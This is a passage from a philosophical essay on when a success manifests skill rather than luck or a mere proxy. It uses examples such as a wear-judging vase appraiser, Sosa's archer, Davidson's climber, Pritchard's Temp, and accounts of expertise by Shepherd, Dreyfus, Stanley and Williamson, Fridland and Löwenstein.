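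Another dealer might know that the owner kept her real vases behind glass and let her children play with the fakes. This dealer too would judge by wear, and her verdicts in this house would match Kevin's. But she would have a good reason to trust wear here and would ignore it elsewhere, so she seems to be using the cue skilfully. If so, no list of permitted cues could separate skilled judges from unskilled ones. But this explanation already relies on the idea of competence, so it cannot define it.

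### A proxy that scores 95%

An invented example shows how a proxy can mislead a tester. Suppose the collection contains 50 Ming vases and 50 forgeries. Of the Mings, 48 are in perfect condition and two are chipped. Of the forgeries, 47 are worn and three are pristine. Kevin calls every worn or chipped vase a forgery and every other vase a Ming, so he is right about 48 + 47 = 95 of the 100.

An expert who ignores wear judges nine in ten vases correctly, whatever their condition. She scores about 90 on this collection, so Kevin ranks above her on the test. The testers then choose 40 more vases, 20 of them chipped Mings and 20 pristine forgeries.

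| Vases | Kevin, who goes by wear | The expert | Someone tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the collection | 95 right | about 90 right | about 50 right |
| 40 chosen to break the match | 0 right | about 36 right | about 20 right |

Kevin's accuracy always equals the proportion of vases whose condition matches their authenticity. The expert scores 90%, so he will beat her on any set of vases where that proportion is above 90%. His 95% therefore depends on the collection as well as on his method.

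His score of zero is also more informative than a score of 20 would have been. Someone tossing a coin would get all 40 wrong only about once in a trillion attempts, so Kevin isn't guessing, and his verdicts depend on the wrong thing. But the score doesn't estimate how well he would do at work, because the testers deliberately chose vases on which his method fails. If he goes back to the collection, he will still be right 95% of the time.

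The testers could have found a clue in the first set of results. Kevin's five mistakes were all on the two chipped Mings and the three pristine forgeries. The expert would make about ten mistakes, and on average fewer than one of them would be on those five vases. But nobody would notice the pattern unless they had thought to look at wear. Similarly, the test on the 40 new vases only rules out reliance on wear. If the expert had been relying on the dealer's labels, and the new vases had the same kind of labels, she would still have done well.

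### What if the proxy never fails?

Suppose that wear matched authenticity in all 100 vases and in every other vase too. Harding and Sharadin's concession about rules of thumb would then allow that Kevin could detect forgeries by using wear as a heuristic. This is because they think a method succeeds by coincidence only if it would go wrong in some possible case.

Much depends on what "every vase" means. If Kevin has memorised every Ming vase in existence, he can conclude that any vase he doesn't recognise is a forgery, and he will be right even about forgeries that nobody has made yet. He would be wrong only about an undiscovered Ming. But if another man judges by wear, and wear merely happens to match authenticity in all the vases that exist today, the next careful forger will fool him. So the memoriser has the better claim to the ability, even though both men would judge every existing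 vase correctly.

If wear and forgery could never occur without each other, there would seem to be nothing wrong with using wear to identify forgeries. A doctor who diagnoses a disease from a symptom that nothing else can cause is not cheating. Harding and Sharadin also accept that no test of behaviour can distinguish two abilities that never lead to different behaviour.

But this could make the thesis about skill much less interesting. If any cue is a right consideration as long as it keeps working in the relevant circumstances, then being sensitive to the right considerations may just mean being reliable in those circumstances. In that case we could talk only about reliability and leave out reasons.

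One might object to this with an example from arithmetic. A girl is asked whether the product of two consecutive whole numbers is odd or even, and she says "even" because she likes the word. One of the two numbers must be even, so she will be right whichever numbers we choose. She is perfectly reliable but has shown no skill at arithmetic. However, someone who thinks reliability is enough can reply that skill at arithmetic covers other questions too. If we ask her about the product of two odd numbers, she will say "even" again and be wrong.

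Some cases are harder for the view that only reliability matters. A person who is sensitive to nothing relevant might be reliable in all sorts of circumstances only because a hidden helper secures every success. Reliability also concerns how someone does over many occasions, while the thesis is about a particular success. The expert who overhears the answer is as reliable as ever, so we cannot infer from her reliability whether this verdict came from her skill.

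## Telling success through skill from success by accident

Aristotle observed that someone can produce a grammatical sentence without being proficient in grammar, either by chance or under another person's supervision. To be proficient, he has to produce the sentence out of his own knowledge of grammar. In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (Marshall, 2016), Sosa said that this passage contains in effect his own concept of *aptness*, which is success through competence. A supervised speaker is harder to tell from a proficient one than a lucky speaker is, because a good supervisor can make sure that he gets every sentence right.

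### The archer

Sosa assesses an archer's shot in the same three ways as a belief. The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it manifests her competence, and *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. Turri explains in *Sosa's bi-level virtue epistemology* that these assessments apply to anything with an aim, even a heartbeat, which nobody intends.

A beginner who shuts his eyes and hits the bullseye makes an accurate shot that is not adroit. If an expert shoots well and a gust carries her arrow wide, her shot is adroit but not accurate. Now suppose one gust blows her arrow off course and a second blows it back, so that it hits the bullseye. This shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the hit was due to the second gust. Sosa kept this example and the three assessments in his later book *Epistemic Explanations*.

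"Competent and successful" is a weaker description than "successful because competent". It is true of any archer who shoots well and hits the target, whether or not the skill caused the hit. Similarly, a man may take a pill and lose a headache that was about to go away anyway.

A success can depend on a skill, and be partly caused by it, without being apt. The "because" in "succeeded because of skill" therefore can't be defined just by whether the person would have failed without the skill. The archer whose arrow the wind blew off course and back would have missed if she had shot clumsily, since the same two gusts would have carried the arrow somewhere else. Susanne Mantel, who has extended Sosa's scheme to acting for reasons, points out that the archer's competence is also among the causes of the hit, since it gave the arrow its initial speed and direction.

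A hit can show skill even if something outside the archer helped, so we can't just rule out outside help either. A steady breeze may push an arrow towards the bullseye, and a good archer aims to one side to allow for it. The breeze contributes to the hit, but she took account of it, which she could not have done with two freak gusts.

Beliefs can also be true by accident. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes Roddy, who looks into a field, sees what looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is actually looking at a sheep-shaped object, but a real sheep happens to be standing out of sight behind it. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, yet most philosophers deny that he knows there is a sheep there. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used them in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief may not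 be knowledge. Turri reports that Sosa treats this case like the archer's, saying that Roddy's belief is true and competent but isn't true because it is competent.

### The climber who let go

In 1973 Donald Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. The climber's desire for that result caused it, but he never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally.

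This is a problem for the view that an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it. Philosophers who hold the view usually add that they must cause it "in the right way", but Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, remarks that this phrase hides a lot of theoretical work. In cases of *deviant causation*, the right mental states cause the right result, but in a way that keeps it from being the agent's achievement. In Kearl's example, the result is a belief. Ham believes that P, and that if P then Q. While he is wondering whether Q, a hammer hits him on the head and scrambles his brain so that he comes to believe that Q. His new belief fits his evidence perfectly, but he did not infer it.

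The archer shot well, and luck affected the outcome only after the arrow left the bow. The climber's luck came earlier, between his wish and the movement of his hand, so he performed no act that we could call well done.

### What "because" might mean

Sosa explains aptness as success that manifests competence. He takes manifestation as basic and leaves it undefined, relying on our familiarity with it from dispositions such as fragility, which a glass manifests when it shatters on a stone floor. But suppose a prankster has fitted the glass with a small explosive that goes off as soon as the glass touches the floor. The glass is fragile and it shatters on landing, but the shattering does not manifest its fragility, because the blast would have destroyed a steel cup too.

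The climber is like the glass with the explosive. He can open his hand when he decides to, but its opening manifested a tendency to lose his grip when he is horrified, not that ability. This verdict seems right, but Sosa's account gives it only if we can already tell which of the climber's dispositions was manifested.

John Greco tries to say more about "because". Any event has many causes, and when we explain it we pick out the *salient* ones. Which causes are salient depends on what was unusual and on what we want to know. The police may blame a crash on the driver's speed, while a road engineer blames the bend. On Greco's view, a success is due to an ability if the ability is salient in explaining the success. The two gusts are salient in explaining the archer's hit because they were so unusual. Anyone explaining why the climber dropped his companion would mention his nerves, not his ability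 to control his hands.

But salience can change when skill does not. Suppose that a champion archer shoots well the day after recovering from a fever. If her husband asks why she did so much better than yesterday, the natural answer is that the fever has gone. Her skill is not salient, since she had it yesterday too, but her hits today still manifest it. Greco could reply that we should ask instead whether the hits are to her credit. That would get the right result, but we would then be using the idea of credit to choose the explanation, when we were supposed to use the explanation to decide who deserves credit.

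Pritchard raises a different problem for views on which ability must be the overarching explanation of a success. Jenny gets off a train in a strange city, asks the first person she meets for directions, and believes the correct answer she gets. Most philosophers would say that she now knows the way, but what the other person knew mainly explains her success. Jenny contributed something, since she would not have asked an obvious tourist or believed a manifestly false answer. Pritchard therefore requires only that a success be creditable to the person's ability "to a significant degree". His example is persuasive about knowledge, but it seems to be a weaker objection to a strict account of skill. Jenny may know the way, but she hasn't shown any skill at finding her way around the city. At most she has shown some skill at choosing whom to ask.

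Mantel asks what it takes to act *for* a normative reason, and not just in the way the reason favours. Aptness alone isn't enough. Sosa told Marshall that a hunter's shot could be outstandingly apt even if the hunter is an assassin and the prey is his victim. Mantel therefore redefines success as doing what a normative reason favours. The agent acts for that reason if this success manifests a competence to do what reasons of that family favour.

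She divides this competence into three parts in her 2018 book (quoted in Cunningham 2021, *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons*). The *epistemic* sub-competence is the ability to represent reasons correctly, as when a driver sees that a child has run into the road. The *volitional* sub-competence is the ability to be motivated by that belief to do what the reason favours, here to stop. The *executional* sub-competence is the ability to act on that motivation, here by pressing the brake.

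Davidson's climber presumably has no good reason to drop his companion, so he fails Mantel's test at the start. In a variant of the case, the man on the rope is already dead and his weight is pulling the climber off the ledge, so the climber has an excellent reason to let go. He sees this and wants to let go, but the thought unnerves him and his hand opens before he can do anything about it. He has represented the reason correctly and has the right motivation, but the execution is at fault, because his hand did not open through any ability of his to carry out what he wanted. Mantel's account thus shows where the process went wrong. Still, his hand did just what he was motivated to make it do, and we need to know what manifestation is to explain why this doesn't manifest his executional competence. Mantel leaves that open, saying that her account is compatible with treating dispositions as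 basic and also with some future analysis of them in terms of causes.

One advantage of Mantel's account is that a reason need not cause the action. Tonight's frost can't cause a gardener to cover her plants this afternoon, but it may be the reason for which she covers them. On this view, the gardener can track the frost through an indicator, such as a weather forecast.

### Doing right only to fit in

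The same problem arises in ethics. Cunningham says it is right not to buy from shops that rely on sweatshop labour, but that someone who avoids them only to fit in with his ethically conscious friends deserves no moral credit. His action lacks what philosophers call *moral worth*. He is like Ben, the chess player who made a winning move because his sponsor liked to see a rook there.

A right action done from a good motive can still lack moral worth. Leo goes to a charity gala because he believes it will raise money for the homeless, but the organisers plan to embezzle the money. Going is still the right thing to do because he promised to meet a colleague there, which he has forgotten. His good motive led him to the right action only by accident.

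Cunningham argues that even acting on the very consideration that makes an action right isn't enough for credit. Lucy takes her children to school because she promised her partner that she would, and the promise does make it right. But she thinks that even an unimportant work meeting outweighs a promise to family, unless keeping the promise would also make her happy, as it would this morning. If she had expected a dull trip, she would have gone to the meeting, so her response to the right consideration would not change with the circumstances in the way it should. Cunningham holds that she deserves no credit at all, though some readers may want to give her a little, since she does care about keeping her promises.

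Cunningham thinks that excluding Lucy by requiring people to do the right thing because they believe it is right would ask too much. In Cunningham's example, a painter called Johan paints beautiful portraits but believes that only pictures of nature can be beautiful. He would deny having any skill at producing beautiful paintings, yet he clearly has it, and his portraits are not beautiful by accident.

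Cunningham holds that a person acts for a reason when the action manifests *knowing how* to respond to reasons of that type. Errol Lord had already proposed that reacting for a reason manifests know-how. Mary hears her neighbour cry for help and rushes round, because she knows what to do when someone is in need. Steve hears the same cry and goes too, but only so that people will see him doing the right thing. Only Mary's action manifests knowing how to respond to someone's need.

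A person can have the know-how without being able to put it into words. Kearl describes Billy, a competent cyclist who believes that to turn right you start by steering right. In fact you start by steering left, as Billy does whenever he turns right. Al, a novice at darts, hits the bullseye with his first dart and misses with all the others. Kearl says that Billy turns the bicycle intentionally but Al doesn't hit the bullseye intentionally, because only Billy manifests the knowledge that makes up the ability. He suggests that "in the right way" could mean in a way that manifests this knowledge. Davidson's climber fits the suggestion, since he knows how to let go of a rope but doesn't manifest that knowledge when his hand slackens.

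Cunningham uses an example to argue that knowing how to respond to reasons is more than a reliable disposition to respond correctly. Daisy hears her housemate John cry out in pain and goes upstairs to help. John is a masochist who is enjoying himself, so she has no reason to help him. But another housemate, Tom, knows that she is coming and thinks it would be funny to make her decision correct, so he shoots John with a pellet gun, causing him pain he did not choose. Daisy now has a good reason to help, but only because she was already on her way. We can add that Tom is always at home and never misses a chance to play this joke, so Daisy could not easily have gone wrong. Her disposition is reliable, but it still seems to be luck that she did what the reason favoured.

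Cunningham answers with a *Success Constraint*, on which an action manifests knowing how to do something only if the person succeeds in doing it. If a pianist makes so many mistakes that she hasn't really played the fugue, she hasn't manifested her knowledge of how to play it. Lord's position is less clear. Cunningham reads him as accepting the constraint in 2017 but suggesting in 2018 that it is enough for certain statements about what the person would do to be true.

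Sosa seems to disagree with the constraint, because he says that an archer's well-aimed shot manifests competence even if a gust makes the arrow miss. The disagreement may be mostly verbal, because Sosa can say that the shot manifests her competence at shooting, while Cunningham can say that nothing manifested her knowing how to hit the target, since she didn't hit it.

The constraint does not obviously exclude Daisy's case, because helping John is correct by the time she reaches his room, so her response meets the constraint. Cunningham may be relying on the order of events. Daisy had no reason to help when she set off, so her setting off did not manifest the know-how, and Tom's shot changed nothing in her. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what her action was a response to, not only on whether it succeeded.

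### A real barn among fakes

Barney is driving through the countryside and sees a barn. He believes it is a barn, and he is right. But he doesn't know that most of the things nearby that look like barns are only façades. If he had looked at almost any of the others, he would have been wrong.

Pritchard denies that Barney knows he is looking at a barn, because his belief is not *safe*, meaning that it could easily have been false. But Pritchard also thinks that Barney's ability explains his success. Unlike Roddy, Barney sees the thing that makes his belief true, and he recognises it in the ordinary way. Pritchard compares him to a pianist playing in a room that could flood at any moment. She could easily have been underwater and unable to play, but she is still using her ordinary ability.

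Turri makes a similar point about the archer. Even if she was lucky that nobody drugged her before the competition, and so could easily have missed, the hit is still to her credit. Sosa once held that knowledge requires safety. He dropped this requirement when he came to identify knowledge with apt belief, and he is willing to say that Barney knows.

Greco would first ask which ability is in question. If the context calls for telling barns from façades, Barney doesn't have that ability, so his success can't be due to it. This fits with the need to say exactly which ability someone claims. Barney's verdict manifests his ability to recognise barns in ordinary countryside, but it isn't evidence that he can tell a barn from a good façade.

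The accounts of acting for a reason have more trouble with Barney. Suppose it starts to hail and he runs to the barn for shelter. Cunningham requires that a person know the fact that is his reason. If Pritchard is right that Barney doesn't know he is looking at a barn, then Barney didn't run there for the reason that it was a barn. This is an odd result, since he saw the barn, ran to it and kept dry. Mantel requires only a belief that manifests epistemic competence, so her verdict depends on whether Barney's competence can operate in a district full of façades. In Sosa's terms this is a question about the situation, and we can't answer it from the definition of acting for a reason.

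Suppose that Barney drives on and calls everything that looks like a barn a barn. If one in twenty is real, he will be right about 5% of the time. His few successes come from the same ability that he uses at home, though someone who knew only his score might conclude that he can't recognise a barn. A particular success can therefore manifest a competence even where the performer is very unreliable.

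### The thermometer and the hidden helper

In Pritchard's other example, a man is perfectly reliable without being competent. The man, called Temp, reads the temperature of a room off a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading wanders at random within a certain range. But a helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat. Whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, the helper makes the room's temperature match the reading, so Temp is always right.

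Temp's beliefs are as safe as beliefs can be, but he doesn't know the temperature. Pritchard says that they have the wrong *direction of fit* with the facts. A working thermometer's reading changes to match the room's temperature, but here the temperature changes to match the reading. Pritchard concludes that no condition requiring beliefs to match the facts across a range of possible cases can exclude Temp, because it ensures only that the beliefs and facts agree, not that the beliefs depend on the facts.

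A longer test would not expose him either. Twenty vases are usually enough to catch a coin-tosser, but Temp would be right about the temperature every day, however long the test lasted. He would still have no skill at telling the temperature if the helper followed him everywhere with a portable heater and cooler, which would make him reliable wherever he went. So someone who thinks that skill is just reliability can't explain his lack of skill by pointing out that he would do badly in any other room.

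Sosa and Greco can both explain why. On Sosa's account, the match between Temp's beliefs and the room's temperature manifests the helper's competence. On Greco's, the helper is the salient part of any explanation of the match. Mantel's account gets the same result only if epistemic sub-competence is more than a reliable disposition to represent the facts correctly, since Temp has such a disposition as long as the helper is there. Cunningham interprets Mantel as meaning a reliable disposition, and complains that she doesn't make clear which kind of reliability she means. She could adopt Sosa's requirement that a competence have its basis in the person who has it. But people who read working thermometers also depend on something outside themselves, so this requirement would need careful wording.

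Suppose instead that the helper leaves the room alone, reads a good thermometer of his own, and sets Temp's thermometer to match. Now Temp's beliefs follow the temperature in the right direction, and his position is much like Jenny's when she asked for directions. We might even say that he knows how warm it is. But the only skill he shows at judging temperature is reading a dial. Getting the direction right is therefore not enough for skill, because the competence that explains the success may belong to someone else.

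Pritchard's solution is that a person knows something only if their belief is safe and its being safely true is creditable to their ability to a significant degree. Barney fails the safety requirement and Temp fails the ability requirement. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that this ability requirement is too weak to guarantee the right direction of fit. It may be too weak because Temp uses his eyesight and his understanding of numbers every time he looks at the dial, and he would not get the temperature right without them. To deny that this is a significant contribution, Pritchard has to say what kind of contribution counts.

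### Does "manifests" explain anything?

Like Sosa, Mantel and Cunningham rely on manifestation, and Kearl uses it to explain what the right kind of causation is. An obvious objection is that a notion nobody has defined can't explain much. Molière mocked a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, and saying that the archer's hit shows skill because it manifests her competence may seem no better.

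Sosa replies that an account can use a notion without defining it, as long as we understand it well enough to apply it. We already use the notion of manifestation for fragile glasses and many other ordinary things, so he didn't invent it to deal with knowledge. Every explanation has to leave some notions undefined, including his rivals' explanations. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

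This is a good reply to the charge of emptiness, because Sosa's account makes the substantial claim that Roddy's belief and the twice-blown arrow fall short for the same reason. The account is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know whether a particular success manifested a competence. She can't learn this from the word alone, and has to find out what produced the success. A film of the arrow's flight would show the two gusts. For the climber, she could ask whether his hand would have opened even if he had decided to hold on. For Temp, she could switch off the heating, open a window, and see whether the reading falls.

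## How much responsiveness to reasons a skill requires

A chess player may compare moves for ten minutes before choosing one, while a tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to compare shots. Both can be highly skilled. So if a success shows skill only when sensitivity to the right considerations explains it, we need to know how much sensitivity is required and whether the performer has to think about those considerations at the time.

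### Three grades of sensitivity

The philosopher Shepherd holds that sensitivity to reasons helps explain skill, and distinguishes three grades of sensitivity. People are *behaviourally* sensitive to the reasons in some area if what they do reliably fits those reasons over a wide enough range of circumstances. They are *psychologically* sensitive if their perception, attention, emotions and similar capacities reliably track the reasons. They are *cognitively* sensitive if they tend to recognise the reasons as reasons, and this recognition guides their reasoning, planning and behaviour.

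A driver who slows down whenever the road is icy is behaviourally sensitive to ice. If she slows because she notices a shine on the tarmac that makes her uneasy, she is psychologically sensitive to it too. If she also thinks of the ice as a reason to slow down, and allows extra time for the journey, she is cognitively sensitive to it. Shepherd requires her to have some minimal grasp of the concepts she uses and of how they bear on action, but not to have mastered the concept of a reason.

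The grades of responsiveness usually occur together in humans, because perception and attention guide behaviour. But someone could have the behavioural grade alone. Temp, whose hidden helper adjusted the room's temperature to match his broken thermometer, was behaviourally sensitive to the temperature, though nothing in him kept track of it. So behavioural sensitivity is too weak for the thesis unless we also say something about what makes the behaviour fit the circumstances.

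### From finding a reason to acting on it

Shepherd divides the handling of reasons into five phases. A surgeon whose patient suddenly starts to bleed looks for the source (*finding*) and sees that a torn vessel calls for a clamp (*recognition*). She compares clamping the vessel with packing the wound (*assessment*), decides to clamp it (*response*) and does so (*implementation*). If the clamp slips, she may have to repeat the earlier phases. An experienced surgeon may get through all of this in a moment and without special effort.

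The phases largely match Mantel's three sub-competences. They also show how a person can make up for a weakness in one phase by being very good at another. A surgeon with slightly slow hands may do well because she spots trouble early.

According to what Shepherd calls the reasons-sensitive ideal, cognitive sensitivity is the main explanation of skill. He illustrates the ideal with David Foster Wallace's description of a sixteen-stroke point between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. Wallace says Federer began to set up the winning shot four or five strokes earlier, lulling Nadal with slow balls to the same spot and then pulling him out of position. On this reading, Federer won because he understood the point better than Nadal did. Shepherd doesn't vouch for this account of Federer's thinking, and he argues that skilled people often do better by departing from the ideal.

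### Trading sensitivity for speed

Handling reasons explicitly takes time and attention, which are limited. Practice makes some sequences of behaviour automatic, and so faster and less tiring, but also more rigid. In Shepherd's example, a hungry woman can choose between her kitchen and a street of restaurants, and then among the cupboards or restaurants there. She could weigh the pros and cons at every step. But if she has made these choices often enough, she may go straight from feeling hungry to the kebab shop. This saves effort but makes her less likely to consider anything else, even when she has plenty of time.

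Any step in such a sequence can become automatic. She might reason her way to a tapas bar and then order the usual dish without thinking, or head for the kitchen automatically and then consider carefully what to cook. In activities where the same situations keep coming up, the speed gained from automation may outweigh the loss of flexibility. But Shepherd doubts that automatic responses could account for all skill, because in complex activities the best response to a cue often depends on what else is going on. He expects highly skilled people to respond automatically where flexibility isn't needed and to be sensitive to reasons where it is.

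Some experiments suggest that people can learn when to be flexible. Shepherd cites a 2017 study by Senne Braem, who gave participants larger rewards for switching between tasks than for repeating one. They then began to switch more of their own accord. In another 2017 study, Chiu and Egner taught people to associate certain stimuli with the need to switch, and they then switched with less delay. So a cue may sometimes automatically trigger a more flexible way of working.

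Shepherd also mentions skill that depends on tricks. A relief pitcher in baseball may know only one pitch but throw it extremely well, although he can't respond to most of the reasons that bear on pitching. Another player may make up for modest physical gifts by reading the game closely. Shepherd concludes that two people could probably be about equally skilled yet differ vastly in their sensitivity to reasons.

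In an invented example, two tennis players, Carla and Dev, try to judge which side each serve will come to. Carla looks at the server's stance, grip and position. On the half of serves where she has time to take these in, she picks the correct side 90% of the time. On the other half she does no better than chance, at 50%. Overall, she is right on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of serves. Dev looks only at where the server tosses the ball, reacts automatically, and is also right 70% of the time.

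If slower servers give Carla time on every serve, she will be right 90% of the time, while Dev may stay at 70%. Against a server who always tosses the ball to the same place, Dev will drop to 50% and Carla will do as well as before. They are equally good against the opponents they have met so far, but calling them equally good at reading serves would be misleading without specifying the opponents.

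### What the trade-off does to the thesis

If the thesis required cognitive sensitivity to explain every skilled success, Shepherd's argument would refute it. Dev doesn't recognise the toss as a reason while he is moving, but his good returns are not flukes. The argument also gives a reason not to measure people's skill by how many reasons they respond to.

But the thesis could instead require sensitivity to the considerations that matter for a particular performance, without requiring sensitivity to everything that matters in baseball. When the relief pitcher throws a strike, he responds to the distance to the plate, the feel of the ball and the position of his arm. He may not recognize the reasons for throwing a different pitch, but he doesn't need to recognize them to throw this one well.

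Tricks remain awkward, because Kevin's habit of sorting vases by wear is a trick too. The difference seems to lie in how far the trick works compared with how much the performer claims. Dev can fairly claim to read serves from players whose toss gives them away. Kevin claimed to detect forgeries in general, and his trick worked in only one collection. (The same issue arises for AI systems that may run on many small heuristics.)

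A performer may also have responded to many of the relevant reasons before the performance. A pianist may have chosen her fingering months ago, for good reasons she has since forgotten, and use it tonight without thinking. Her earlier choice only partly explains why she plays the passage well, because she still has to adjust to the weight of the keys on tonight's piano.

### Do experts need to think?

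Hubert Dreyfus thought that experts at their best don't act for reasons at all. With his brother Stuart, he described five stages of learning a skill, in which the learner comes to see the situation in an increasingly detailed and unified way. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson 2017) quotes his comparison of rules to the training wheels on a child's bicycle. The learner needs them at first, but it would be silly to suppose that a skilled cyclist still has them in invisible form. Dreyfus thought that an expert has likewise stopped following rules, even unconsciously. He called the expert's state *absorbed coping* and held that any thinking would disrupt it.

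Dreyfus therefore rejects the cognitive grade for experts who are fully absorbed in a task. But he thinks they notice fine distinctions that a beginner misses, and that the situation draws them to act in one way or another. This sensitivity is at least close to the psychological grade.

Some well-known experiments seem to support part of his view. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), the psychologist Sian Beilock and her colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while either listening for a particular tone or attending to their swing and saying "stop" the moment they finished it. The golfers putted more accurately while listening for the tone. The researchers also had footballers dribble a ball around a row of cones while either listening for a particular word or keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their right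 foot dribbled faster while listening for the word, whereas novices did better while attending to the foot. Experienced players also did better while attending to the foot when they used their less practised left one.

These results count against the idea that experts consciously guide every touch of the ball, since listening for a word should then have slowed them down. The left-foot result also suggests that practice with the particular movement matters, rather than general expertise. But the experiments don't show that thinking harms experts' performance. Keeping track of the side of one's foot is odd for a footballer, and quite different from thinking about where the defenders are. Similarly, a golfer can study the slope of the green without attending to her wrists.

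There is also evidence that experts do think. Buskell, in *How to be Skilful*, cites work by Barbara Montero and Cory Evans arguing that expert players of chess, one of Dreyfus's favourite examples, deliberate and calculate a good deal. Stanley and Williamson also object to Dreyfus's reasoning. Even if experts don't follow general rules, they may still act for reasons, because a reason can concern a single situation. For example, a basketball player may fake a throw because this defender is likely to fall for it now, and she could not have learned that from a general rule.

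### Skill as a disposition to know

Stanley and Williamson hold that being skilled at something means being disposed to form knowledge suitable for guiding it. A skilled conversationalist tends to know when to speak, and a skilled cook tends to know whether the soup is ready. The knowledge may last only a moment and be impossible to put into general words. On this view, an action shows skill if such knowledge guides it.

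Stanley and Williamson support the view with research on cricket, where the ball may travel at up to 160 km per hour and change direction when it bounces. Advanced batsmen start to predict the ball's path before the bowler releases it. They use the movement of the bowling arm relative to the hand, mainly between when the bowler's front foot lands and when the ball is released. Researchers have found that skilled players use this information differently from novices, and elite players differently from skilled ones. Stanley and Williamson find it natural to describe the better batsmen as quicker to know where the ball will go.

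Their view also explains why strength isn't a skill. If one person can bench-press 100 pounds and another 150 with the same technique, they differ in ability but may be equally skilled, because they know the same things about how to grip the bar and when to push hardest.

It is less clear which of Shepherd's grades the view requires. The facts a skilled person knows are among her reasons for acting, so she does more than track them with her senses. But Stanley and Williamson allow that she can act on the knowledge automatically, and they don't say she must classify a fact as a reason. If the batsman has to know that the ball will pitch short, the requirement seems to fall between the psychological and cognitive grades. If he has to know that he *ought* to step back, the requirement is very nearly cognitive sensitivity.

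Skill may not always involve knowledge. Barney's success in identifying the one real barn seemed to manifest his ordinary ability to recognise barns, but Pritchard denies that he knew it was a barn. If Pritchard is right, either that ability isn't a skill or a true belief can manifest skill without being knowledge.

### Keeping a performance on course

Ellen Fridland thinks both Dreyfus and the defenders of knowledge leave out *control*, which Buskell describes as the capacity to keep a performance on track when something disturbs it. Her 2014 account divides control into three kinds. *Strategic control* covers goals and plans, as when a tennis player keeps hitting to an opponent's weak backhand. *Attentional control* automatically directs the senses to what is likely to matter, given those plans. *Motor control* makes tiny, rapid adjustments to the movement. Fridland's example is the gymnast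 Gabby Douglas, who could recover if her foot slipped slightly when she landed on the beam.

Fridland's view therefore combines Shepherd's grades of sensitivity. Strategic control involves something like cognitive sensitivity, though the tennis player may exploit an opponent's weak backhand without consciously thinking about it. Attentional control is a clear case of psychological sensitivity. Motor control also has to respond to the situation, but it does so too quickly for conscious thought to guide it.

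Fridland criticised an earlier account by Stanley and John Krakauer, on which knowledge selects an action and trained motor abilities carry it out. Buskell agrees, and asks what knowledge could have prompted Federer to hit a ball backwards between his legs against Novak Djokovic in 2009. To cover every such shot, a player would need an enormous stock of knowledge. This objection is weaker against Stanley and Williamson's account, because a disposition to form new knowledge in each situation doesn't require such a stock. They still need to explain how the player comes to know so quickly what to do.

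Buskell also thinks that Fridland separates thinking from automatic behaviour too sharply. Montero, a former professional dancer, reports that dancers silently remind themselves, for example, to keep an arm up. After enough practice the reminder may come automatically, but it works by making the dancer attend to her arm. Some skills hardly involve movement. A poet can write a poem by hand, dictate it or tap it out in Morse code. A comedian improvising with others needs to find the right line, and has no settled plan because she can't tell what the others will say next.

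Buskell therefore proposes two more general features. *Normative sensitivity* is the ability to sense what is going wrong, what could be better and what opportunities are arising. An architect may see at once that a door is too high without having any exact height in mind. *Opportunistic robustness* is the ability to respond by keeping the performance going and even improving it. A devoted concertgoer may hear that the violins are out of tune but be unable to tune one, so she has the sensitivity without the robustness. Buskell suspects that nobody could have the robustness without any sensitivity.

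Since this sensitivity is often a feeling that comes before reflection, Buskell requires the psychological grade and treats explicit thinking as one form of it. This seems to describe the comedian better than Fridland's account does, but it is rather general. Nearly any successful activity involves noticing that something is wrong and correcting it, so we learn little about a particular skill from the two features until we know what the person notices and how she responds.

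### Guidance by understanding

In *Know-how as Competence*, Löwenstein (2017) defines knowing how to do something, which he calls "competence", as a reliable ability to meet the standards of an activity because one's understanding of those standards guides one. Without that guidance, a person has only a *mere ability*. However well we digest food, for example, we don't know how to do it. Newborn babies hold their breath and make rudimentary swimming movements when placed in water. Even if this counts as swimming, Löwenstein says, they don't know how to swim, because their movements are only reflexes.

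Löwenstein insists that this doesn't rule out automatic skill. A man walking down the street may read an advertisement he would prefer not to read. He didn't decide to read it, but he still used his ability to read.

Löwenstein explains how understanding can guide something so automatic by borrowing the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between what people ought to *do* and what they ought to *be* like. We ought to be people who feel grateful for a kindness. Nobody can feel grateful just by deciding to, but we can criticise ourselves for ingratitude and try to improve. Similarly, a reader of German ought to be someone who takes a sign saying "Parken verboten" to mean that parking is forbidden. If he acquired the habit by learning what the words mean, and would correct himself if he misread them, his understanding still guides him indirectly when he reads the sign without meaning to.

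So Löwenstein requires something like the cognitive grade, but not at the moment of acting. A person's understanding of the standards need only have shaped her habits and still regulate them. This fits the pianist who chose her fingering months ago, and it explains how Beilock's footballers could be skilled without attending to their feet.

Cunningham's painter Johan is a difficult case for Löwenstein. Johan paints beautiful portraits but believes that only pictures of nature can be beautiful. If understanding a standard means having true beliefs about it, Johan doesn't understand beauty in portraits, and so would lack a skill he plainly has. Löwenstein could reply that Johan shows his understanding when he repaints a mouth until it looks right, whatever he says about beauty afterwards. This reply is plausible, but it makes understanding look much more like the sensitivity Buskell describes.

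### Fred and the floaters

The thesis uses sensitivity to reasons to explain when a success manifests competence. In *The Place of Reasons in Epistemology*, Sylvan and Sosa argue that a person often needs competence to have a reason in the first place, so the stronger claim that competence is responsiveness to the right reasons gets the order of explanation backwards.

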